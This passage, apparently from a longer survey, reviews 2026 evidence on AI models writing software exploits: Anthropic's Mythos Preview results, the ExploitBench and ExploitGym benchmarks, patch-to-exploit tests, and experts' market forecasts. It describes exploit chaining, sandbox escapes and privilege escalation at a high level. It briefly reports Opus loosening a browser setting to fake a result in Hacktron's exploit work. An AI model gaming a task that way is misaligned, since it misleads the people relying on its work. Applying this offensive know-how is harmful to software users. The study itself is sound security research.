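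Outsiders could check little of this at the time. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the team withheld the details and published only cryptographic fingerprints of some reports and exploits. Once the team releases a document, anyone can use its fingerprint to confirm that the team had it in April. The fingerprints don't show whether an exploit works or how much of it a person wrote.

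### What the model did alone

The team's scaffold was much like the script Carlini had used on the Linux kernel, with each copy of the model looking at a different file. The copies started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain serious flaws, and another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. The scaffold contained no expert knowledge of a particular target.

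When the team also asked for exploits, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing server and wrote an attack that gave a stranger on the internet full control of the machine. This took several hours, with no human involvement after the first request. Calif's operator had needed 44 prompts to get an exploit for the same flaw from Opus 4.6. As Calif had noted, though, the target was easier than a modern Linux kernel.

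On Linux, the model produced nearly a dozen exploits that each combined two to four flaws. In one, the first flaw revealed where the kernel was in memory, the second exposed the contents of an important record, and the third let the exploit write to memory the kernel had already freed. Mythos Preview found and combined the flaws by itself, which is the skill Ptacek had predicted. But each exploit crossed only one barrier, the one between an ordinary user and the kernel.

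The team also gave the model a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them gained full control. One of the two exploits the team described in detail took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Both exploits need a network-administration privilege that most hardened machines deny to ordinary users. In a few cases the model referred to published instructions for exploiting the same flaw, so some of these results relied partly on memory.

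A broader search covered about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, with one run on each. Mythos Preview took full control of the program's execution in ten cases, all on fully patched software, while Opus 4.6 never did.

### The browser chain that people helped to build

Carlini and colleagues wrote that, for several browsers, the model found the flaws it needed to read and write memory and combined them into an exploit without help. Staff then "worked with" the model to make the exploits more severe. In one case they produced an attack that let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. In another they added a sandbox escape and a privilege escalation, so the attacker could write to the operating system's kernel once a victim opened a web page.

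That second attack is a full chain by any ordinary definition, but it is unclear how much of it the model built. In their introduction, Carlini and colleagues credit the model with a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the browser and operating system sandboxes. They later list a browser sandbox escape among the exploits it wrote autonomously, but this may be a different exploit. They do not say how many prompts the extension took, who chose the additional flaws, or how often the finished attack worked.

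The safest reading is that the model built a chain under human direction. The team directing it says it has extensive experience exploiting memory flaws. Ptacek had imagined teenagers getting full browser chains from an agent, but nothing Anthropic published in April shows that a novice could have done this.

### Where it failed

Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. The team attributed this to the kernel's layered defences. Unlike a local attacker, a remote attacker cannot run programs on the machine to learn how its memory is arranged, and can only send messages and watch the replies.

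The model also failed to escape from a virtual machine. It found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps customers' systems apart on a shared cloud server. The flaw let a program inside one virtual machine corrupt memory on the host. An attacker could easily use it to crash the host, but the model could not turn it into a working exploit. In March, the commenter staticassertion had cited a virtual machine as an example of a layer that would stop an agent. One failed attempt on one flaw supports that view only modestly, because the flaw may have been too weak for anyone to exploit.

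Like Mathias Payer, Carlini and colleagues concluded that defences that mainly make exploitation tedious would become much weaker against models, while hard barriers would keep their value. They classed address randomisation as a hard barrier, although the model had repeatedly defeated it on Linux, usually by exploiting an additional flaw.

### Attacks on the Firefox and Chrome script engines

In the announcement, Anthropic reported rerunning its March test on Firefox's script engine, in which Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, which became the most widely repeated number from the announcement, and came close in 29 more attempts. Both tests ran without the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences.

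Online notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, under the headings *Section 3* and *Firefox 147*, describe the test. The researchers sorted the known crashes into 50 categories and gave the model five attempts at each, so its 181 successes came from 250 attempts, a rate of 72.4%. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, and the rate fell to 4.4% when the researchers removed them.

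The 181 successes are therefore mostly repeated exploits of two flaws. Mythos Preview could recognise an easy flaw and exploit it reliably, which Opus 4.6 could not do. Most of the remaining Firefox flaws were either still too hard for it or too limited for anyone to exploit. Mythos Preview used four distinct flaws to run its own code, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), published in May, tested models with more of the defences switched on. Seunghyun Lee had reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, and David Brumley works at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. They gave models 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, along with the patch for each. V8's own sandbox and address randomisation stayed on, but the engine ran without the rest of the browser, so there was no process sandbox to escape.

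A model had three attempts at each flaw and up to 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of thinking followed by an action. Verifiers built into the engine checked 16 abilities without using a model as a judge. They tested each exploit under three memory layouts, so an exploit that copied an address from an earlier run would fail.

| Furthest stages, out of 41 flaws | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
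|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gains a primitive inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gains a primitive outside V8's sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs the attacker's code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These results come from runs without reminders. In a second version, the test software sent automatic reminders to models that stalled or stopped early, and Mythos Preview exploited 16 flaws to run its own code. Cheng and colleagues got the better-known figure of 21 out of 41 by combining the two versions, which gave the model six attempts at each flaw instead of three. GPT-5.5 also completed one exploit, for $17.80, using OpenAI's own scaffold.

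Mythos Preview cost $204 per attempt on average, so its 123 attempts without coaching cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a flaw against the current version of V8.

The weaker models often stopped with many turns left, and Lee and Brumley concluded that a larger budget would probably not have gotten these models past V8's sandbox. Heelan's forecast that spending on tokens would limit how many exploits a group can build therefore applies only once the group has a model that can do the work.

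Anthropic's involvement is a reason for some caution. Lee and Brumley write that they conducted all the experiments, but Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran the Claude models and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. Automatic verifiers leave little room for generous scoring, so who ran the models probably did not affect the scores much.

The model may also have remembered some methods, because the flaws were public and several had published exploits. The changing memory layouts stop a model from copying addresses but not from copying an approach. Two of Mythos Preview's exploits are harder to explain by memory. Bugcrowd reported that one targeted a flaw with no public exploit, and that the other was the first exploit for its flaw to work on x86-64, the processor type in most PCs.

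### A plan that two experts had dismissed

Lee found the most surprising exploit when he read the transcripts. It attacked a V8 flaw from 2023. Published exploits for that flaw relied partly on luck, but the one Mythos Preview wrote worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the same approach with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote him as saying the model used it "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique".

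In March, Ptacek's most expert acquaintance had wondered whether agents could rediscover techniques that nobody had written down. Lee's account is direct evidence that a model has done so at least once, and Lee was well placed to know what was public. The account weakens the argument that models can only repeat what researchers have published.

This is a single case, and two people had thought of the plan before the model did but rejected it because of the labour and precision it required. A model has an obvious advantage in such work, since it doesn't tire. The case is weaker evidence about techniques that depend on an idea only a private team has had, because nobody has tested a model against exploit sellers' unpublished work.

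Mark Dowd described reliability as most of the commercial work. Mythos Preview improved on the reliability of human exploits, but only against one fixed version of V8 in a test environment. Lee and Brumley did not test whether exploits would work on other versions or unfamiliar devices, and they warn against treating their scores as a success rate for real attacks.

Lee and Brumley both ranked the model below the best human researchers. In The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Lee compared it to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. Brumley, writing for Bugcrowd, considered it comparable to a well-trained specialist and better than most researchers who attempt such targets. Bugcrowd sells AI companies environments for training models to do this work, so it benefits if customers think models are improving quickly but still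 have more to learn.

### Success with defences off and on

*ExploitGym* measured how much standard defences matter. Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 of 898 tasks with those defences switched off and a limit of two hours per task. An exploit counted as a success only if it fetched a protected secret and a judge model confirmed that it had used the intended flaw.

Mythos Preview fetched the secret in 226 tasks, 69 of them through a flaw other than the one it was given. The researchers found that models sometimes switched to a more useful flaw nearby, or abandoned the given one as hopeless and searched for another. The benchmark counts these cases as failures, but an attacker building a chain could use any flaw that worked.

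The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with defences such as address randomisation and V8's sandbox switched on.

| Target | Tasks | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |

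Forty-five of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits survived the defences. Some of the loss may be chance, since a model that solves a hard task once may fail on another try, but the defences clearly stopped a large share of the attacks. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel under both conditions, so Anthropic's model was not ahead at every stage of an attack.

The 17% success rate understates the model's skill in one respect, because an unknown number of the flaws cannot lead to code execution. The benchmark's designers told the research group Epoch AI that 60% to 70% of the flaws probably can. If 65% can, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

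When the researchers extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks at the end. Heelan had asked for tests of whether models keep improving with a larger budget, and Mythos Preview did on these tasks.

### From patches to exploits

In June, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly models could turn a newly published patch into an exploit. The patch shows an attacker where the flaw was.

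The first test used 18 security patches for Firefox's script engine, which again ran outside the browser and its process sandbox. The model saw the source code changes but not Mozilla's own test, and had no internet access. Mythos Preview worked out how to trigger 14 of the flaws and wrote working exploits for eight. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released publicly, wrote two. The first Mythos exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. If an attacker had started when Mozilla published the first fix, the exploit would have been ready 18 days before users could install the corrected Firefox.

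For the second test, the researchers chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code, so the models worked from the compiled program and an approximate reconstruction of its code. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash the system. It turned eight into exploits that raised a user with few rights to SYSTEM, the account with full control of a Windows machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each. No other model produced such an exploit, although Opus 4.8 built most of the necessary primitives in several attempts.

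Xiao and colleagues call these eight exploits "full exploit chains" because the model had to combine several primitives to get past the kernel's mitigations. As the term is used for browsers and phones, none of them is a full chain, because each is only a privilege escalation.

They also wrote that a lone operator with no special expertise could now turn a month's patches into exploits "in a single afternoon". But their Firefox test took 12 hours and produced exploits for fewer than half of the patches, and security researchers had built the test environment and the verifiers. Their finding on cost is better supported. A few thousand dollars is a small sum for any criminal group, and Microsoft had rated most of the 21 flaws as unlikely to be exploited.

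By June, Mythos Preview had, in separate tests, taken over a script engine, escaped V8's internal sandbox and gained full control from an ordinary Windows account. None of the tests required it to escape a browser's process sandbox. The only evidence that it could was Anthropic's description of exploits that the company had not yet released.

### How much help a public model needed

Few people outside Anthropic's programme could use Mythos Preview that spring. Hacktron, the security company that attacked Discord's outdated copy of Chrome, recorded how much help a researcher had to give Opus 4.6, which anyone could pay to use.

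The work took a week. Over 22 sessions, Opus tried 27 approaches that failed before it found one that worked. The researcher eventually stopped letting it choose and pointed it to a promising flaw, which it exploited after about a day. The researcher then picked a publicly documented V8 sandbox escape for it to add. Discord's main window had no process sandbox, so two flaws were enough. Several other applications on the researcher's computer would have required a third, and the researcher "ran out of patience" before trying.

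The researcher helped mostly by supervising, which meant ending sessions that were making no progress and redirecting the model. The researcher did not operate the debugger or explain how V8 works. Opus lost track of what it had already tried and guessed at memory positions instead of checking them. At one point it changed a setting that let web pages start other programs, then opened the calculator without exploiting anything. When Opus got stuck on a problem the researcher didn't understand either, the researcher had to study it before giving further directions.

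Hacktron valued the researcher's 20 hours at about $4,000, nearly twice the $2,283 cost of the tokens. In Lee and Brumley's test, Mythos Preview escaped V8's sandbox and ran its own code on 18 flaws without a researcher supervising it. The tasks differed, since Lee and Brumley gave the model a flaw and its patch, while Hacktron spent much of its budget finding a suitable flaw. But Mythos Preview seems to have largely overcome the problems Hacktron described, such as losing track of failed attempts and not recovering from them.

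### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

On 11 June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits.

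The review also explained why some people had seen little difference between the two models. Several early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others relied on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to companies searching their own code, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose developers had already used other AI tools on it.

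The security company AISLE reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That supports the doubts about discovery but provides little evidence about exploits. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AISLE asked the models to reason about how an exploit might work but did not have them build one.

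Epoch AI's index also has a weakness, because much of the seven-month lead comes from a few new tests, including *ExploitBench*, *ExploitGym* and one that Anthropic helped to create. Anthropic ran its own model on all three. The British government's AI Security Institute, a more independent evaluator, describes the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* as "a step up over previous frontier models", with the clearest gains in simulated attacks that require many steps. Those simulations involve breaking into computer networks, so they test sustained planning more than the ability to exploit a browser.

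Chauvin, who co-wrote the Epoch AI review, wrote in the follow-up *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that models had gone from barely succeeding against real targets to being very good at exploiting them. The evidence supports this for single components with a known flaw, but it is weaker for whole browsers, where the published tests removed at least one barrier.

Cheng and colleagues forecast on 22 May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and May 2027. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which Epoch AI judged modestly better than the Preview. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in its security tests.

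## How practitioners revised their forecasts from April to July 2026

By the spring of 2026, few practitioners still disputed that a model could write a working exploit, but they disagreed about how much of a full chain would still need an expert and how much harm cheap exploits would do. Mathias Payer, a computer scientist who studies software security, expected exploits to become a commodity. Mark Dowd, who sells exploits to governments, and Ari Herbert-Voss, chief executive of the AI security start-up RunSybil, still saw essential work for experts. Michał Zalewski, who wrote one of the best-known fuzzers, agreed that models could now match researchers like him, but he thought zero-days mattered less than his profession believed.

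### The case that chaining no longer needs people

Payer published *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* on 20 April, thirteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He thought models had made "an immense jump" in exploitation within three or four months and predicted that agents would destroy the exploit market by making exploits "a cheap commodity".

He reasoned that defences that are tedious to bypass no longer deter attackers, and that an agent can carry partial results, which a person once had to sort, from one stage of the work to the next. He considered the whole job "now promptable", meaning that someone can ask an agent to do it.

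Payer also wrote that agents could develop a crash "into full chains", but he gave no example. He may have meant the whole path from a suspected bug to a working exploit, because he modelled part of his account on Carlini's March talk, in which the exploits each crossed a single barrier.

Staff at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tried Mythos Preview, saw a clear improvement in the model's ability to combine several vulnerabilities into a working demonstration. They also complained that models in general report bugs whether or not the code has any, and that findings hedged with words like "possibly" far outnumber the solid ones. A working demonstration shows that a bug is real, so a model that can build one saves people much of the work of judging its reports.

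Payer's prediction that exploit chains will become a commodity depends on more than cheap construction, because government customers also pay for reliability and upkeep. Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes that pay for bug reports, drew heavily on Dowd's talks and interviews for *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026). He gave the hypothetical case of a $7 million chain that costs $200,000 a month to maintain. After three years, the buyer would have spent more on maintenance than on the chain. Payer did not discuss maintenance, but his prediction becomes plausible if agents can also repair a chain after every software update.

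He gave no date either. His judgement that agents favour attackers applied only to "their current state", and he hoped that code would improve once developers had worked through an initial flood of genuine bug reports.

In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic forecast that models comparable to Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to 12 months. In its April announcement, the company had said that it expected defenders to benefit more in the long term, but thought attackers might benefit first if AI companies released such models carelessly. It had given Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could fix important software before others had an equivalent.

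"Widely available" is ambiguous. It could describe an equally strong model that an AI company sells to everyone while blocking requests for exploits, or one that people run on their own machines, where nobody can reliably enforce such a block. Ptacek's forecast for open-weight models, the end of December 2026, falls early in Anthropic's window. Neither forecast implies that a novice could build a browser chain by then, because Anthropic's staff had helped Mythos Preview extend the one it built. A short window suited Anthropic because it made the restricted release look prudent and gave companies a reason to join the programme quickly.

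### The case that experts keep the hardest targets

Dowd was using AI in his own work when he appeared on the Three Buddy Problem podcast on 24 April. The topics Security Conversations listed for the episode include his choice between the leading models and locally run ones, and watching AI "tear through a firmware backdoor". He was sceptical of the idea of "Mark Dowd in a box", a model that could replace someone like him.

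Ellis paraphrased Dowd's reasoning from a 2026 podcast interview, apparently the same one. Dowd said that people with deep knowledge of a platform gain more from AI than others, because they know where to look and what to ask. The possible flaws a model suggests in a large program all sound plausible, but an experienced researcher can dismiss the wrong ones and spend the time on the rest.

In 2025, many practitioners expected models to find bugs and people to exploit them. The human advantage Dowd describes comes earlier, in choosing which ideas about possible bugs deserve attention, so a model that could exploit every flaw it was given would not refute his argument.

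Ellis generalised this, claiming that AI widens the gap between experts and amateurs at the very top of the market and narrows it in the middle. As evidence he cited the 2025 final of DARPA's contest, in which teams of elite security specialists took the first three places. The contest is weak evidence for his claim because expert teams had built the competing systems, so it never compared experts with novices using the same models, and its rules did not require exploits. Ellis also gave a counterexample, the September 2025 study *Breaking Android with AI*, in which models made some progress towards full control of Android devices without an expert steering them. The models did not produce a chain against a current Google phone.

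At the Black Hat Asia conference in Singapore in April, Herbert-Voss gave a different reason why security experts would "still have plenty to do". According to DigitalToday, which relayed a report in The Register, he said that several open-source models running together could match Mythos Preview at finding bugs, partly because different models catch different flaws. But he thought people would still have to tune the models and assess their reports, since AI, like fuzzing, produces too many alerts.

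Accounts of Herbert-Voss's talk differ on how good Mythos Preview was. DigitalToday reported that he called it strong on everything from easy bugs to complex ones. A summary of Dark Reading's report says the model showed major gains only on shallow, low-severity bugs. It also says that models could now chain exploits autonomously, and that the time from bug to exploit had fallen from five months in 2023 to ten hours in 2026. If the summary is accurate, Herbert-Voss no longer thought that exploit building required humans, but still thought that validating findings and judging their real-world impact did. His view would then match Dowd's only in part.

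Like the judgements that Aitel and Geer had reserved for people in 2025, that work limits defenders more than attackers.

His claim about open models is also stronger for finding bugs than for exploiting them. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's account of its test of small open-weight models, concludes that the lasting advantage lies in "the system into which deep security expertise is built", not in the model. But as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out, AISLE's researchers acknowledged that building working exploits might require a model as strong as Mythos Preview. AISLE and RunSybil both sell such systems, so both gain if customers believe that the model matters less than the expertise around it.

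### Chain prices at the top and bottom of the market

Dowd's episode also covered whether AI would turn zero-days into a commodity and how it would affect the price of chains. Ellis, writing the same day, expected the middle of the market to shrink. He thought a few government customers would keep paying millions of dollars for full chains, while many smaller buyers, such as local police forces, would buy tools that unlock a phone at the press of a button.

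Software makers would divide in a similar way. In Ellis's paraphrase, Dowd said that they have the same models as attackers, usually far more computing power, and perhaps exclusive access to some tools. As the cost of writing software falls, makers can rebuild large blocks of vulnerable code and the systems that deliver fixes in much less than the two years it once took. Apple and Google can benefit quickly because they control their own updates. Ellis thought that less sophisticated makers would face more zero-days than they could patch.

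Ellis supported the first half of this with figures from Google showing that memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 as its engineers adopted a safer programming language. The figures show that a large software maker can remove whole types of flaw, but not that AI makes this faster, because most of the decline came before coding agents could do such work.

AI could raise or lower the price of a chain. It reduces the work of building one, but it also makes other people more likely to find the same flaws and have them fixed. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in a 2017 study, which Ellis cites, that researchers independently rediscovered 12.7% of flaws in a year. The research organisation RAND put the figure at 5.76%, using a private collection of zero-days.

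If each flaw in a five-flaw chain faces the same independent risk and any discovery leads to a fix, the probability that all five survive the year is about 74% at RAND's rate and 51% at the higher one. If AI doubled the higher rate, the probability would fall to 23%. A seller who can cheaply replace a flaw that has been fixed would lose less, but a customer who wants uninterrupted access would have to pay for the replacements. The price of a single exploit could therefore fall while the price of dependable access rose.

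Public prices are poor evidence because brokers' offers can be far above what sellers receive. In 2024, the broker Crowdfense advertised up to $7 million for an iPhone chain, $5 million for an Android chain, and $9 million for an attack by text message that needs no action from the victim. Ellis contrasts an advertised maximum of $20 million with about $162,000 per exploit in one known case.

Ellis's split market and Dowd's emphasis on expertise both favour people who sell exploit chains at the top end of the market. But if software makers can rebuild their code as quickly as Dowd says, his company's work also becomes harder.

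### Zalewski on how companies are really breached

Zalewski, known online as lcamtuf, wrote American Fuzzy Lop, a standard fuzzer. In a June episode of Security Cryptography Whatever, *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026), he guessed that automated tools already found 80% or 90% of the flaws that browser makers fix. But he called the change brought by language models fundamental, said that "the technology is real", and told security staff to use it. He was somewhat depressed that a computer could now match or beat people at the research he had always enjoyed, for much less money.

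He doubted the importance of that research. "Zero days were generally not how enterprises get popped", he said, and having five times as many would not fundamentally change the situation. Companies don't know which machines they own, they install updates late, and their employees make mistakes. He thought Bitcoin had arguably changed company security more in 15 years than anything researchers had presented at conferences. Before Bitcoin, ransomware gangs could collect only what victims could send through services like Western Union.

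Incident figures partly support Zalewski's claim. Ellis cites a 2025 report by the security company Mandiant, in which exploits were the most common way into a victim's network, at 33% of investigations, ahead of stolen credentials at 16%. But that 33% includes attacks on known flaws that the victim had not patched. Google counted only 90 zero-days used in real attacks in 2025, while Chauvin puts the number of vulnerabilities made public that year at about 48,000. However, three of the four most exploited flaws of 2024 were zero-days in security products such as the gateways that employees use to connect from home. The claim holds better for browsers and phones than for those products.

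One of the podcast's hosts explained this by saying that before AI, the use of zero-days was limited by demand and "not supply constrained at all." Few capable people want a career breaking into computers, the host said, and those who do can usually attack something unpatched. The episode also included a story about an early Uber investor who had asked why Anthropic didn't give Mythos to the US government to hack China before announcing it. The reply was that a shortage of exploits is not what keeps the US military out of Chinese systems.

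Ptacek, another host, called himself the group's "maximalist" on AI and vulnerability research, but he agreed about the most famous targets. He said the attackers worth worrying about already had exploits for Chrome, so cheaper ones might not change much. He thought researchers concentrated on Chrome and iPhones largely for competitive reasons.

Zalewski also saw an "inherent symmetry" in finding bugs, because software makers can use any tool that attackers can. If zero-days became more plentiful, Google, Microsoft or Apple could spend more on searching their own code until the old balance returned. He found less symmetry elsewhere, since an attacker can write a convincing email to a particular executive much more easily than a company can reliably detect it. Intruders can also let an agent act recklessly inside a victim's network, because they lose nothing if it deletes a database there.

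Heelan had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about live networks, where he thought a single mistake could expose the operation. They seem to have had different attackers in mind. A spy who hopes to stay hidden for months can't risk using a noisy agent, but a ransomware gang that plans to announce itself within days often can.

Zalewski's position is consistent with models building full chains. Even if a model produced a complete iPhone chain from one prompt, he would still be right if most companies continued to lose their data through stolen passwords and late updates. Refuting him would require evidence that new zero-days had become a main cause of break-ins.

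The podcast's hosts suggested several ways that could happen. Demand may grow when the price falls. One speaker suggested that groups in Southeast Asia who now run technical-support scams might find it worth using AI-built exploits on some of their victims. Such groups never bought $7 million chains, so the old market is weak evidence of what they would do with exploits that cost a few hundred dollars.

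Ptacek objected by pointing to the history of SQL injection, a technique for inserting commands into a website's database. Within months of its first publication, software that had been hard to break into became easy to attack. He tried it on his first paid security test and got in on the first attempt. He suspected that other kinds of flaw remained unused only because too few experts had time to develop them. For example, researchers know that a program can leak secrets through tiny differences in timing, but they seldom turn such leaks into attacks, and agents could do that work. Zalewski answered that everything he had seen so far resembled known flaws. He thought entirely new classes would require further breakthroughs, though he could not rule them out.

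A host who works on Chrome thought the worst burden would fall on engineers. Chrome has about 20 million lines of C++ code. At an illustrative rate of one serious flaw per thousand lines, it would have 20,000, and a team that fixed ten a day would need more than five years. Engineers usually can't tell which flaws an attacker could use, so they have to treat them all as dangerous. An exploit company needs only enough flaws for its next few products, so it would have less work even if both sides had the same model.

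### Forescout reverses its verdict

Forescout's first test, in 2025, produced the headline "Vibe hacking hasn't caught up to vibe coding — yet", which compared hacking by asking an AI in plain language with the growing practice of programming that way. Forescout repeated the same four tasks after Anthropic's April announcement, this time with the models working as agents that could run commands and analysis tools. All eight models solved both bug-finding tasks. Four exploited the simple buffer overflow without help, and two of those, Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5, also solved the harder exploitation task.

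Forescout's headline comparison sets these results against failure rates of 55% and 93% a year earlier, but the earlier test covered many more models, including weak ones from criminal forums. Five of the eight new models came from families that Forescout also listed for 2025, and comparing models within those families shows more clearly what changed.

| Family | Exploitation tasks solved in 2025 with a researcher's help | Exploitation tasks solved in 2026 alone |
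|---|---|---|
| Claude | First only | Both |
| Gemini | Both | First only |
| OpenAI | Both | Refused both |
| DeepSeek | Neither | Neither |
| Qwen | Neither | Neither |

Measured this way, the number of solved tasks fell from five to three. Forescout's choice of DeepSeek model also makes the new results look better, because a different one, DeepSeek V3, had solved the hardest task in 2025 with a researcher's help. The advance was that a researcher no longer had to operate the debugger, pass results back or correct small mistakes. Without that help, Gemini 3 Pro was sidetracked by small errors in its commands on the harder task and abandoned its plan.

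Forescout's researchers had called autonomous exploit writing far off. A year later, after running their own test, they wrote that the best public models could find and exploit flaws for inexperienced attackers. This is a clear reversal, although it concerns simple exploits for single flaws. The models may have seen solutions in training, because the exploitation tasks came from a public hacking game. Forescout sells an AI security product and device-tracking services for companies, and its advice to customers after the test included tracking every device.

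The retest included a more realistic search for flaws in OpenNDS, software that runs the login pages of many public Wi-Fi networks. Forescout's researchers had already examined an old version by hand, and they removed some of the easier flaws. Each model had five attempts to find a critical flaw that would let a stranger run code. Five of the 40 attempts succeeded, three of them by Opus 4.6. One of those three found a flaw that the researchers had missed and that still affected the latest version. Kimi K2.5, which had solved both exploitation tasks, reported false flaws in all five of its attempts.

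In another experiment, agents did most of the judging of models' reports that Herbert-Voss had reserved for experts, though Forescout's researchers built the set-up. They ran an agent-based tool called RAPTOR on the latest version of OpenNDS. The tool raised 72 alerts and discarded 66 of them as false. The researchers then gave another agent a running copy of the software and told it to trigger the flaws reported in the remaining six. It ruled out four, and the other two were real and previously unknown.

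Forescout also observed that experienced members of underground criminal forums, many of them sceptical a year before, were now teaching newcomers to use AI for tasks such as phishing and testing networks for weaknesses. Most had lost interest in "underground" models and preferred commercial or open-weight ones.

### Chauvin's forecast for 2026 and 2027

In his follow-up to Epoch AI's review, Timothée Chauvin forecast that AI would eventually favour defenders, but only after a "bumpy transition in 2026 and 2027".

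Chauvin reasoned that finding flaws used to take so much labour that attackers and defenders each examined only small parts of all software. They rarely found the same flaws, so attackers could keep using most of theirs. Models can search far more code. If defenders find nearly all the flaws, attackers will have few zero-days left, and developers can eventually remove flaws before releasing a program.

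He estimated that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, had found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code that people had searched with it. He concluded that no later model would find as many old flaws as it had. He said the figure was a guess and asked other researchers for theirs. It rested partly on his view that severe flaws are usually easy to notice for anyone who reads the right code.

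If the estimate is right, full chains should become harder to build in thoroughly searched software, because an attacker needs a surviving flaw at every barrier. But Chauvin listed exceptions to his rule that severe flaws are simple, including use-after-free errors and races, in which the timing of two tasks makes them interfere. Attackers often exploit such flaws in browsers and kernels, and the kernel flaw Heelan found with o3 involved both types. The estimate may therefore be too optimistic for the software that full chains have to defeat.

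Slow updates cause the bumpy part, because each published fix exposes everyone who hasn't installed it. Owners of industrial equipment and internet-connected devices rarely update them, and some can't be updated at all. Fixing many old flaws therefore creates many N-days.

Chauvin expected models to exploit most of the flaws that would be useful to attackers. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of those known to be exploited, while about 4,000 new flaws were rated "critical". He attributed most of this 17-fold gap to attackers' lack of time, and predicted that the difference between the flaws attackers could exploit and those they do exploit would disappear.

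The comparison is rough. According to Ellis, 94 of the flaws that CISA added in 2025 dated from earlier years, so only about 150 were new and the gap is wider. CISA also lists only exploitation that somebody has noticed. Many critical flaws are in products that few attackers care about, so more labour would not close the whole gap.

Chauvin was more worried about intrusions into live networks than about exploits. He expected exploit writing to become less useful as software makers ran out of flaws to fix, but thought AI agents could keep breaking in by other means. Agents could also make it profitable to attack people and small organisations that had been safe because no skilled criminal had time for them. He thought this might raise the cost of cybercrime for vulnerable people at least tenfold, but did not say when. He also did not predict when a model would build a full exploit chain.

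### Where the forecasts conflict

Payer and Dowd disagree about whether an expert's judgement is worth paying for when an agent can try everything. Suppose an expert costs $200 an hour, the rate Hacktron used, and each attempt by an agent costs $11, roughly the price of a run in Anthropic's March test of Firefox. An expert who correctly rejects 30 bad ideas in an hour then saves $330, more than the fee. If an attempt costs less than about $7, the same expert costs more than they save. Cheaper models therefore strengthen Payer's position. Dowd's case is strongest where attempts stay slow or hard to check, as on a locked-down phone that gives little information when an exploit fails.

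Chauvin and the podcast host who spoke of demand disagree about why attackers leave most flaws alone. If attackers lack the labour to exploit them, the number of flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities should rise steeply as models become cheaper. If attackers already have all the exploits they want, it should rise much less. Cheap chains for Chrome or the iPhone would not settle the disagreement by themselves, because a demonstration paid for by a security company creates no new victims.

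The remaining dispute is about how quickly defenders can fix the flaws that are found. Zalewski's symmetry between attackers and defenders holds best for a company that owns its code and can update a billion browsers within days, and holds poorly for a hospital with an old scanner. The podcast's speakers also noted that attackers can tolerate more error than defenders. An attacker would be happy if half of an agent's suspected flaws were real, but an engineer won't install fixes on live systems if one in ten might break them. Attackers may therefore benefit from imperfect agents sooner than defenders do, even against companies that have better models.

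## Full chains built in the second half of 2026 and who did the work

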